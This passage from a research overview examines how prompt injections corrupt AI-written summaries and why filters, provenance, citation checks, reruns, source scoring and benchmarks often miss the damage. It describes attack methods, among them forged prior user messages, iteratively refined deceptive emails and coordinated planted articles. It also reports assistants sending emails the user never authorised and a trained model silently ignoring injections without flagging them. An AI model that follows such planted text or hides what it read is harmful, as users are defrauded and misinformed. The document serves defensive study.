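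Limits on actions can also contain the effects of a corrupted summary. If the mail assistant can only read mail and answer the user's questions, text in the false invoice can't make it delete the real supplier's messages or send out the customer list. If the assistant can't write to its long-term memory, the false account of the invoice won't carry over into later conversations.

Labels can also help people choose what to check. The owner may not have time to reread forty messages, but could check the one from an outside sender that concerns money. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement, in which a person reviewed even low-risk actions, such as writing a file, once the agent had read untrusted content. With a model that always followed the attacker's instructions, this reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 out of 10. The reviewer received about 0.57 review requests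 per ordinary task.

No people took part in this simulation. The researchers assumed that a fresh reviewer would catch 90% of bad actions and that fatigue and repeated requests would lower this rate. A real reviewer who saw only the fluent summary in run B would have no obvious reason to reject it. They would have to open the invoice to find the problem.

### What provenance can and cannot show

Provenance, the record of where each piece of text came from, is more detailed than an integrity label because it can link a sentence in a summary to a particular message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, represents an agent's run as a graph connecting documents, tool calls and claims.

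A summary derives from a message if the agent produced it by transforming that message, but the message supports the summary only if its content gives good reason to accept the summary's claims. In both run A and run B, the line about the invoice derives from message 3, so even a perfectly accurate record of derivation looks the same for the honest summary and the misleading one.

Provenance is most useful when the corrupted output contains a false statement. Suppose the summary states that the accounts department has confirmed the new bank details. A link from that sentence to the invoice email wouldn't prove the claim false, but it would show the owner that the only source for the claim is the email's sender, who would profit from it.

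Links don't help in this way with an omission, because the summary in run B contains no sentence about the bank account. Software could instead look for parts of the messages that the summary left out, but the account number would be one item in a very long list.

The links also differ in reliability. Software can log which messages the agent opened, but someone has to infer which message changed the summary's wording, for example by removing a message and running the agent again. The agent's own citations are the weakest evidence, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or rely on one it doesn't mention. The survey also found that published descriptions of tracing systems don't report protection against later tampering with the record.

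Every provenance record depends on correct initial labels. These systems usually treat whatever the user types or pastes in as trusted, and Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES does the same with data that a developer forgets to label. A monitor with access only to tool calls and results also can't track how the model turned untrusted text into its own words.

A corrupted summary can be trusted as user input without any further attack. Suppose the owner copies it into a request to a second agent, which can make payments. The fraudster's claim that the accounts department confirmed the new details then arrives as the user's own statement, and the second agent's software would label it as trusted.

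## How corrupted output is detected and how it is missed

Software can check documents for corruption before the model reads them, or check the model's answer before the user sees it. With the fraudulent invoice, the first check has to recognise one email as an attack. The second has to notice that the summary either leaves out the new account number or repeats the fraudster's claim that the accounts department has confirmed it.

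### Filters and their false alarms

An input filter is usually a small classifier that scores each document by how closely it resembles known injections and flags any that score above a threshold. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 documents, 1% of them poisoned, and the filter catches 95% of the poisoned ones but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
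| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16%:

P(poisoned | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

Clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the clean ones can produce far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1% of clean documents.

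A poisoning rate of 1% is close to the share of hireEZ résumés that contained hidden text. On the open web, Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, the same filter would raise about 6,500 false alarms for every real one. Their search missed some planted text, so the true ratio may be lower.

A 95% detection rate is also optimistic, because filters mostly look for commands. Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the forged records that Choi and colleagues tested. If 90 of the 100 poisoned documents contained only false claims, and the filter couldn't tell these from clean text, it would catch about 14 of the 100, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

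How the software responds to an alarm matters as much as the error rates. If it deletes every flagged document, it removes 495 honest ones in the first example. The summary then leaves out whatever they contained, which is the kind of omission the defence was meant to prevent.

*CounterSteer*, which proposes a different defence, compares filters on the same 180 AgentDojo attack cases with gpt-oss-20b, an open model. Spotlighting, in the second row, marks untrusted passages instead of removing them.

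| Defence | Attacks that reached their goal | Harmless tasks completed, relative to no defence | Score on the user's task during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 0.551 |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 92.5% | 0.616 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 20.5% | 100% | 0.311 |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 47.2% | 0.167 |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 0.106 |

The two filters that stopped nearly every attack also ruined about half of the harmless tasks. Prompt Guard 2 did no damage when there was no attack, but during attacks it deleted the whole message that contained the planted text, including facts the user needed, so the agent did worse at the user's task than with no defence. An attacker could exploit this to keep an unfavourable discussion out of a product comparison by adding a comment that looks like an injection, so that the filter removes the page.

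Prompt Guard 2 lost nearly all its effect against AutoDojo, a program that keeps rewriting an injection until it works on the defended agent.

### Removing hidden text and marking the rest

Software can also compare the text stored in a file with the text a person would see on the page, and drop whatever is invisible. This doesn't require recognising an attack, so it works equally well against hidden lies and hidden commands.

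This method does not affect visible text, and it can remove text that is hidden for good reasons, such as the picture descriptions that web pages provide for blind readers.

Marking keeps all the text and shows the model which parts came from strangers. The table shows a small benefit for gpt-oss-20b, but with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, spotlighting raised the share of successful attacks from 10.0% to 12.8%. Tags helped somewhat more in Pandey and Bhujang's tests on security logs. But marking offers limited protection for a summary, because the model still has to use the marked text. Labeling an invoice as untrusted doesn't show the assistant whether its bank details are false.

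### When a true claim and a forged one look the same

A better filter might judge a message by its circumstances instead of its wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this approach has a limit too. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

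Five things determine whether a flow of information is proper: the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, its type, and the terms on which it is shared, such as the patient's consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five to an agent's actions. On their account, an attacker supplies a false value for one of them that would make the action proper if it were true. The fraudster's claim that the accounts department has confirmed the new details is a false statement about the terms.

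Their proof compares two situations. In w⁺, the department really did confirm the change, and the supplier's email mentions this. In w⁻, a fraudster has written an identical email. If an agent that pays invoices can observe no difference, it must pay with the same probability p in both situations:

P(pays in w⁻) + P(refuses in w⁺) = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that always refuses is safe from this fraud but also refuses the genuine request, while an agent that always pays also pays the fraudster. An agent that pays with probability p = 0.3 pays the fraudster 30% of the time and turns away the real supplier 70% of the time. The two error rates sum to 1 for any p, so at least one of them is one half or more.

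The proof is valid, but it shows less than the paper's title, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, suggests. A defender can set p to zero and accept the consequences, so the attacker's success isn't inevitable. The proof also assumes that the two situations exist and look identical to the agent, and that everyone agrees which action is proper in each. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the first assumption depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. If the agent can compare the account number with one the supplier confirmed by phone, the situations no longer look the same and the result doesn't apply to them.

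According to a second result, the trade-off persists whatever checks a developer adds. But this result assumes that every set of checks leaves at least one such pair of situations. The assumption rests on an informal argument that attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them. That is plausible for an agent that handles all of someone's correspondence, but less convincing for one that only processes invoices, where a developer can list the few claims that matter and require a check for each.

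An assistant can summarize an email without deciding whether its claims are true, but it can't avoid that decision when making a payment. In a summary, it can write that the email gives a new account number and says the accounts department has confirmed it. That sentence is accurate whether or not the confirmation is real, though the owner then has to check. A filter that must either keep or delete the email can't leave the decision to the owner in this way.

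Models don't reliably preserve this distinction between a fact and a claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write deceptive emails to an assistant running on the same model, and to revise each email using feedback on why it had failed. The user had asked only for reading tasks, so the attack succeeded if the assistant sent any email. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

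The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. In one case, the assistant's reasoning claimed the user had "explicitly stated" the forged words, although the only evidence was the attacker's email. The test made the attack easier because the assistant's standing instructions told it to send emails without asking whenever it judged this appropriate. The test also measured sent emails, not false summaries, but an assistant that made the same mistake while summarising could present the attacker's words as the user's decision.

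The paper also partly tests whether tighter rules block legitimate requests. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined an internal task that the user had authorised with a request to write to an outsider, which the user hadn't authorised. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a rule that outside messages needed approval, this fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two, and the agents still completed the internal task at a high rate. However, none of the scenarios contained an outside message that the user would have wanted sent without asking, so the test couldn't have shown whether the rule blocks legitimate messages, as the argument implies it would.

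### Comparing claims with the cited passages

Checking the finished summary can start with its citations. Software splits the summary into single claims and finds the passage cited for each. A model then classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Researchers call this last step natural language inference.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite accuracy above 90% for such models on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. These pairs aren't attacks, and errors add up across a summary. A model that judged each claim correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all ten claims in a summary correctly only about 35% of the time.

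This check is good at catching statements that appear in none of the sources, such as a figure the model made up. But it passes false statements that the summary repeats accurately from a source. The fraudster's email does say that the accounts department has confirmed the change, so the passage supports the claim. The check would be more useful if it also required the summary to name who made each claim.

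Like provenance links, the check misses omissions because it starts from the sentences in the summary. A search for missing facts would find far too many. Forty messages with ten facts each contain 400 facts, and a five-line summary might include ten of them. If a language model reads the same messages to decide which of the other 390 matter, the planted text can influence it too.

For a narrow task, a developer can decide in advance which facts a summary must include. An invoice summary could always include the amount, the due date and the account number, and ordinary software could compare the account number with the one on file for that supplier. This would catch both errors, because the record on file is independent of the fraudster's email. Few summaries have such a short list of essential facts or such a reliable record to compare them with.

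### Rerunning the task without one source

Another check measures how much each source influenced the answer. The software removes one source, repeats the task and compares the two answers. In the notation used for semantic corruption, the influence of source xᵢ is

Dᵢ = d(A(u, T, X), A(u, T, X without xᵢ))

where d measures the difference in meaning between two answers. A source with an unusually large Dᵢ deserves a closer look.

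Rerunning the task with one source left out each time should work well against a single source that takes over an answer. Removing reviews at random didn't stop ObliInjection, but if the software left out a different one of the 100 reviews in each rerun, 99 of the reruns would probably still contain the attacker's verdict, and the one without the malicious review would differ from the rest.

The comparison is harder when the corruption is subtle, because a model's answer can change even when its sources don't. *CounterSteer* reran identical, clean prompts for tasks that included writing a summary, and a judge model rated only 40 to 64% of the new outputs as equivalent to the old ones. The software would therefore have to run each version several times to separate a source's effect from this normal variation. With forty messages and five runs of each version, that takes 205 runs, including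 five with all the messages.

Influence also doesn't prove that a source is malicious. If one honest reviewer reports a defect that nobody else noticed, removing that review should change the summary. When several planted sources make the same claim, removing one may not change the output. In the FORGE attack, five articles supported the same false story, so removing one would leave four. The attack also changed what the research agent searched for. A rerun that started from the pages already collected would miss that effect, so the software would have to repeat the whole search.

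To detect an omission, the software has to remove the right piece of text. If it removes the whole invoice email, the line about the invoice disappears from the summary whether or not the email contained an injection. If it removes only the planted passage, the new account number should reappear in the summary, which is strong evidence of an attack. But the location of the planted passage is unknown, so the software would have to try removing each paragraph in turn. If the whole document is fabricated, the software can't separate the attack from the content.

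### Scoring sources against one another

Search engines often have several sources on the same subject, so one can be checked against another. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what to do in Paris. Three sources report a severe weather alert. Two others promote an outdoor amusement park and contain injected commands to highlight their message and suppress the rest. An ordinary summariser might recommend the park.

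Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, scores each source before the model writes the final answer:

1. To score one source, a model writes a draft summary from all the other sources and splits it into single claims. The source being scored can't choose the claims on which it will be judged.
2. A model reads every source and records whether it supports each claim, contradicts it or is silent.
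3. Software compares the scored source's answers with those of each other source.
4. Sources that score below a threshold drop out, and the model writes the final summary from the rest.

Simply counting agreement in step 3 would reward a source for supporting everything, because most claims in a typical draft are likely to have some support. Jiang and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. For source i, another source j and claim k, the score is

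S(r_ik, r_jk) − S(r_iℓ, r_jm)

where r is a source's answer, and S is 1 if both sources support or both contradict, and 0 otherwise. The first term compares the two sources' answers to the same claim. The second compares their answers to two different claims, ℓ and m, which the software picks at random. It then averages the result over all the claims and all the other sources.

Suppose there are ten claims, and source j supports six and contradicts four. The average scores for three possible versions of source i are:

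| Source i's answers | Agreement on the same claim | Average agreement on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as j's on all ten | 100% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Supports every claim | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| The opposite of j's on all ten | 0% | 53% | −0.53 |

The method rewards informative agreement. The source that supports every claim agrees with j fairly often but gains nothing, because its answers don't depend on the claim's content. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a source maximises its expected score by checking its facts and reporting them truthfully. They also report experiments in which the method improved factual accuracy and resisted manipulation better than majority-style methods.

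The proof assumes that sources make their errors independently and that the other sources are informative on average. An attacker who controls several pages breaks both assumptions. When Pan and colleagues planted five linked articles, those articles made up more than half of the documents the agent retrieved. The false articles would agree with one another, so the honest pages could get the low scores.

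An attacker may also succeed with one page that is mostly accurate. The proof assumes that a source follows the same reporting rule for every claim, but a page could agree with the others on nine ordinary facts and add one invented test result. The page is judged only on claims taken from the other pages, which wouldn't normally include the invented result. The page would therefore score well, and the final summary could repeat the invented result.

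This method penalizes omissions only slightly. Jiang and colleagues treat silence as a fixed feature of a document, not as a strategy. A source that is silent on many claims gets a lower average score, but a maker that hides only its product's one known defect would lower its score very little. The method also needs several sources on the same question, so it can't help with a private invoice that no other source covers. The model that records each source's answers has to read the attacker's page, so an injection could mislead it as well.

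### Auditing the text and asking a person

CaMeL, one of the defences that Choi and colleagues tested, normally checks the inputs to tool calls but not the final answer. Tallam and Miller propose auditing the answer before anyone sees it. The audit would look for suspicious web addresses, contradictions with the user's task and phrases typical of injected commands. In their example, a PDF contains a fake system message telling the reader to forward a file to an outside address. The agent might copy this message into its summary, and an employee might obey it.

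Such an audit could catch some of the fake security alerts that researchers made Gemini and Copilot put in email summaries. But Tallam and Miller didn't test it, and their bibliography gives an unrelated paper as the source for CaMeL. The audit would probably miss a summary that describes the fraudulent invoice as the usual one, due on Friday, because that description contains no command or web address and fits the user's task. The same is true of the reassuring log summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

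The audit could also penalise honest work. A faithful summary of the inbox would probably warn the owner that one message contains odd text addressed to a machine. If the summary quotes that text, it will include the phrases the audit looks for. The auditor would have to read the original message to tell the warning from an attack, and if the auditor is a language model, the planted text can then influence it.

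A person can make checks that none of these programs can, such as phoning the supplier, but a corrupted summary gives them no reason to.

A company could have someone compare a random sample of summaries with the original documents. If ten of 1,000 summaries are corrupted and the reviewer checks 50, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the corrupted ones, and the reviewer might still overlook the problem. It would be more effective to check summaries about payments or changes of account, provided the reviewer selects them based on the original messages. A selection based on the summaries would miss a fraudulent invoice if its summary described it as routine.

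More frequent warnings may not help either. Tallam and Miller point to prompt fatigue, people's tendency to approve repeated warnings without reading them. They propose asking for confirmation only when an agent changes something, and requiring stronger approval for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. Read-only actions on open data would need only a basic check of where the data came from. This makes sense for preventing hijacked actions, but under a similar scheme for a mail assistant, no one would be asked to review a false summary, because the assistant only reads the mail.

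The evidence on human review is mostly indirect, because the main experiments on poisoned summaries and fabricated reports didn't test how many unsuspecting readers would notice the corrupted text. In the Connecticut lawsuit, a blank area on the page revealed the hidden text.

### What the tests count

Developers rely on tests to learn whether these defences work, but many tests don't check whether the agent's output was corrupted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that in two widely used benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, an attack typically succeeds if the agent makes a tool call that violates its policy. An agent that made no such call but wrote a false answer would usually count as having resisted the attack.

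*CounterSteer* shows how this affects the evaluation of a defence. The paper looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes injected commands the model followed from those it resisted, then subtracts that pattern wherever the model reads a tool result. On five open models, this cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The agents still completed 93–100% of the harmless tasks they could do without the defence.

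The paper counts two outcomes as compromise. In the first, the agent calls a tool the attacker chose. In the second, called parameter manipulation, the agent makes a legitimate call but puts the attacker's content in the targeted argument. The paper also tracks contamination, the leak of injected text into other legitimate calls, but never counts it as compromise.

This is a reasonable way to measure the attacker's control, since a leak that serves no purpose isn't semantic corruption, but the user still gets a wrong report if it contains a stranger's text. Contamination seems to have been rare, however. In the two models the paper tested most thoroughly, it appeared almost entirely in one collection of tool logs, where the detector also raised false alarms when there was no attack.

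Parameter manipulation is more relevant to corrupted output than hijacked tool calls are, because the targeted argument could be the body of a report. It was also the defence's main weakness. In a search over 24 wordings for each case, at least one succeeded in 13 of 18 parameter manipulation cases, compared with 3 of 18 cases of hijacked tool calls. Mild wordings that presented the change as a correction worked best.

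The paper also examined when the model settles on the attacker's value. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity predicted the outcome with a score of 0.53 while the model was reading the planted text, and between 0.82 and 0.90 while it was writing the value, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. If the same holds for other models, a detector that examines only how a model reads a document will miss much of this corruption, because the signal appears later.

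Defences can also damage summaries directly. On clean web pages, a judge rated only 38.5% of the outputs produced with *CounterSteer* as equivalent to the undefended ones. Most of the mismatch comes from normal variation between runs. But *CounterSteer* still scored about 7 to 9 percentage points below other defences that alter the model's input, and a manual check confirmed that some outputs had lost facts. A test that counted only successful attacks would have missed this damage.

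Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar gap when they compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist injections. They gave both models 4,300 emails containing human-written injections and asked for a summary that flagged anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email that the attackers wanted, so both scored perfectly on actions. But Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. The safety training had apparently taught the model to ignore injected text without reporting it.

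A test for corrupted text would need a different design. Researchers would pair each poisoned document with a clean one, list beforehand the facts that a faithful summary must contain, and count the false statements and missing facts in both sets of summaries. Gibney did roughly this for a single email. This method takes more work than checking a log of tool calls, because someone has to decide which facts matter in every document.

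The developers' own results are impressive but leave the same question open. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of all such scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. The model dates from July 2026, so the result may not carry over to its September successor, Opus 5.5. In the Opus 5 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic lists prompt injection under agentic safety, along with the malicious use of coding agents and automated influence operations. This suggests a focus on what agents do, and the zero success rate doesn't show whether a false summary would have counted as a successful attack.

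The security company Gray Swan runs another test that allows repeated attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the results. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the related model Luna. Gray Swan also ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, in which 39 of the 41 scenarios required a harmful action. If the test resembles the competition, it contains very few attacks that aim to corrupt only the agent's text.

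These rankings depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Luna had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.94%, and Sol the highest, at 3.77%. Gray Swan's test put Luna and Sol in the opposite order. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models from the first half of 2026 and found that the big developers published results from different tests, which makes direct comparison unreliable.

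Results for a model may also differ from those for the product built on it. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines indirect injection as malicious instructions in third-party content that try to redirect an agent beyond the user's request. An instruction to leave a deadline out of a summary could fit this definition, but a false claim that the accounts department has confirmed a bank account doesn't, because it contains no instruction and the agent stays within the user's task.

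On these tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the figure is an average over all test queries, and an average can hide a complete failure on a rare type of attack, as may have happened in Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment. If one query in 500 tested for a false summary, and all of those attacks and no others succeeded, the average would still be 99.8%.
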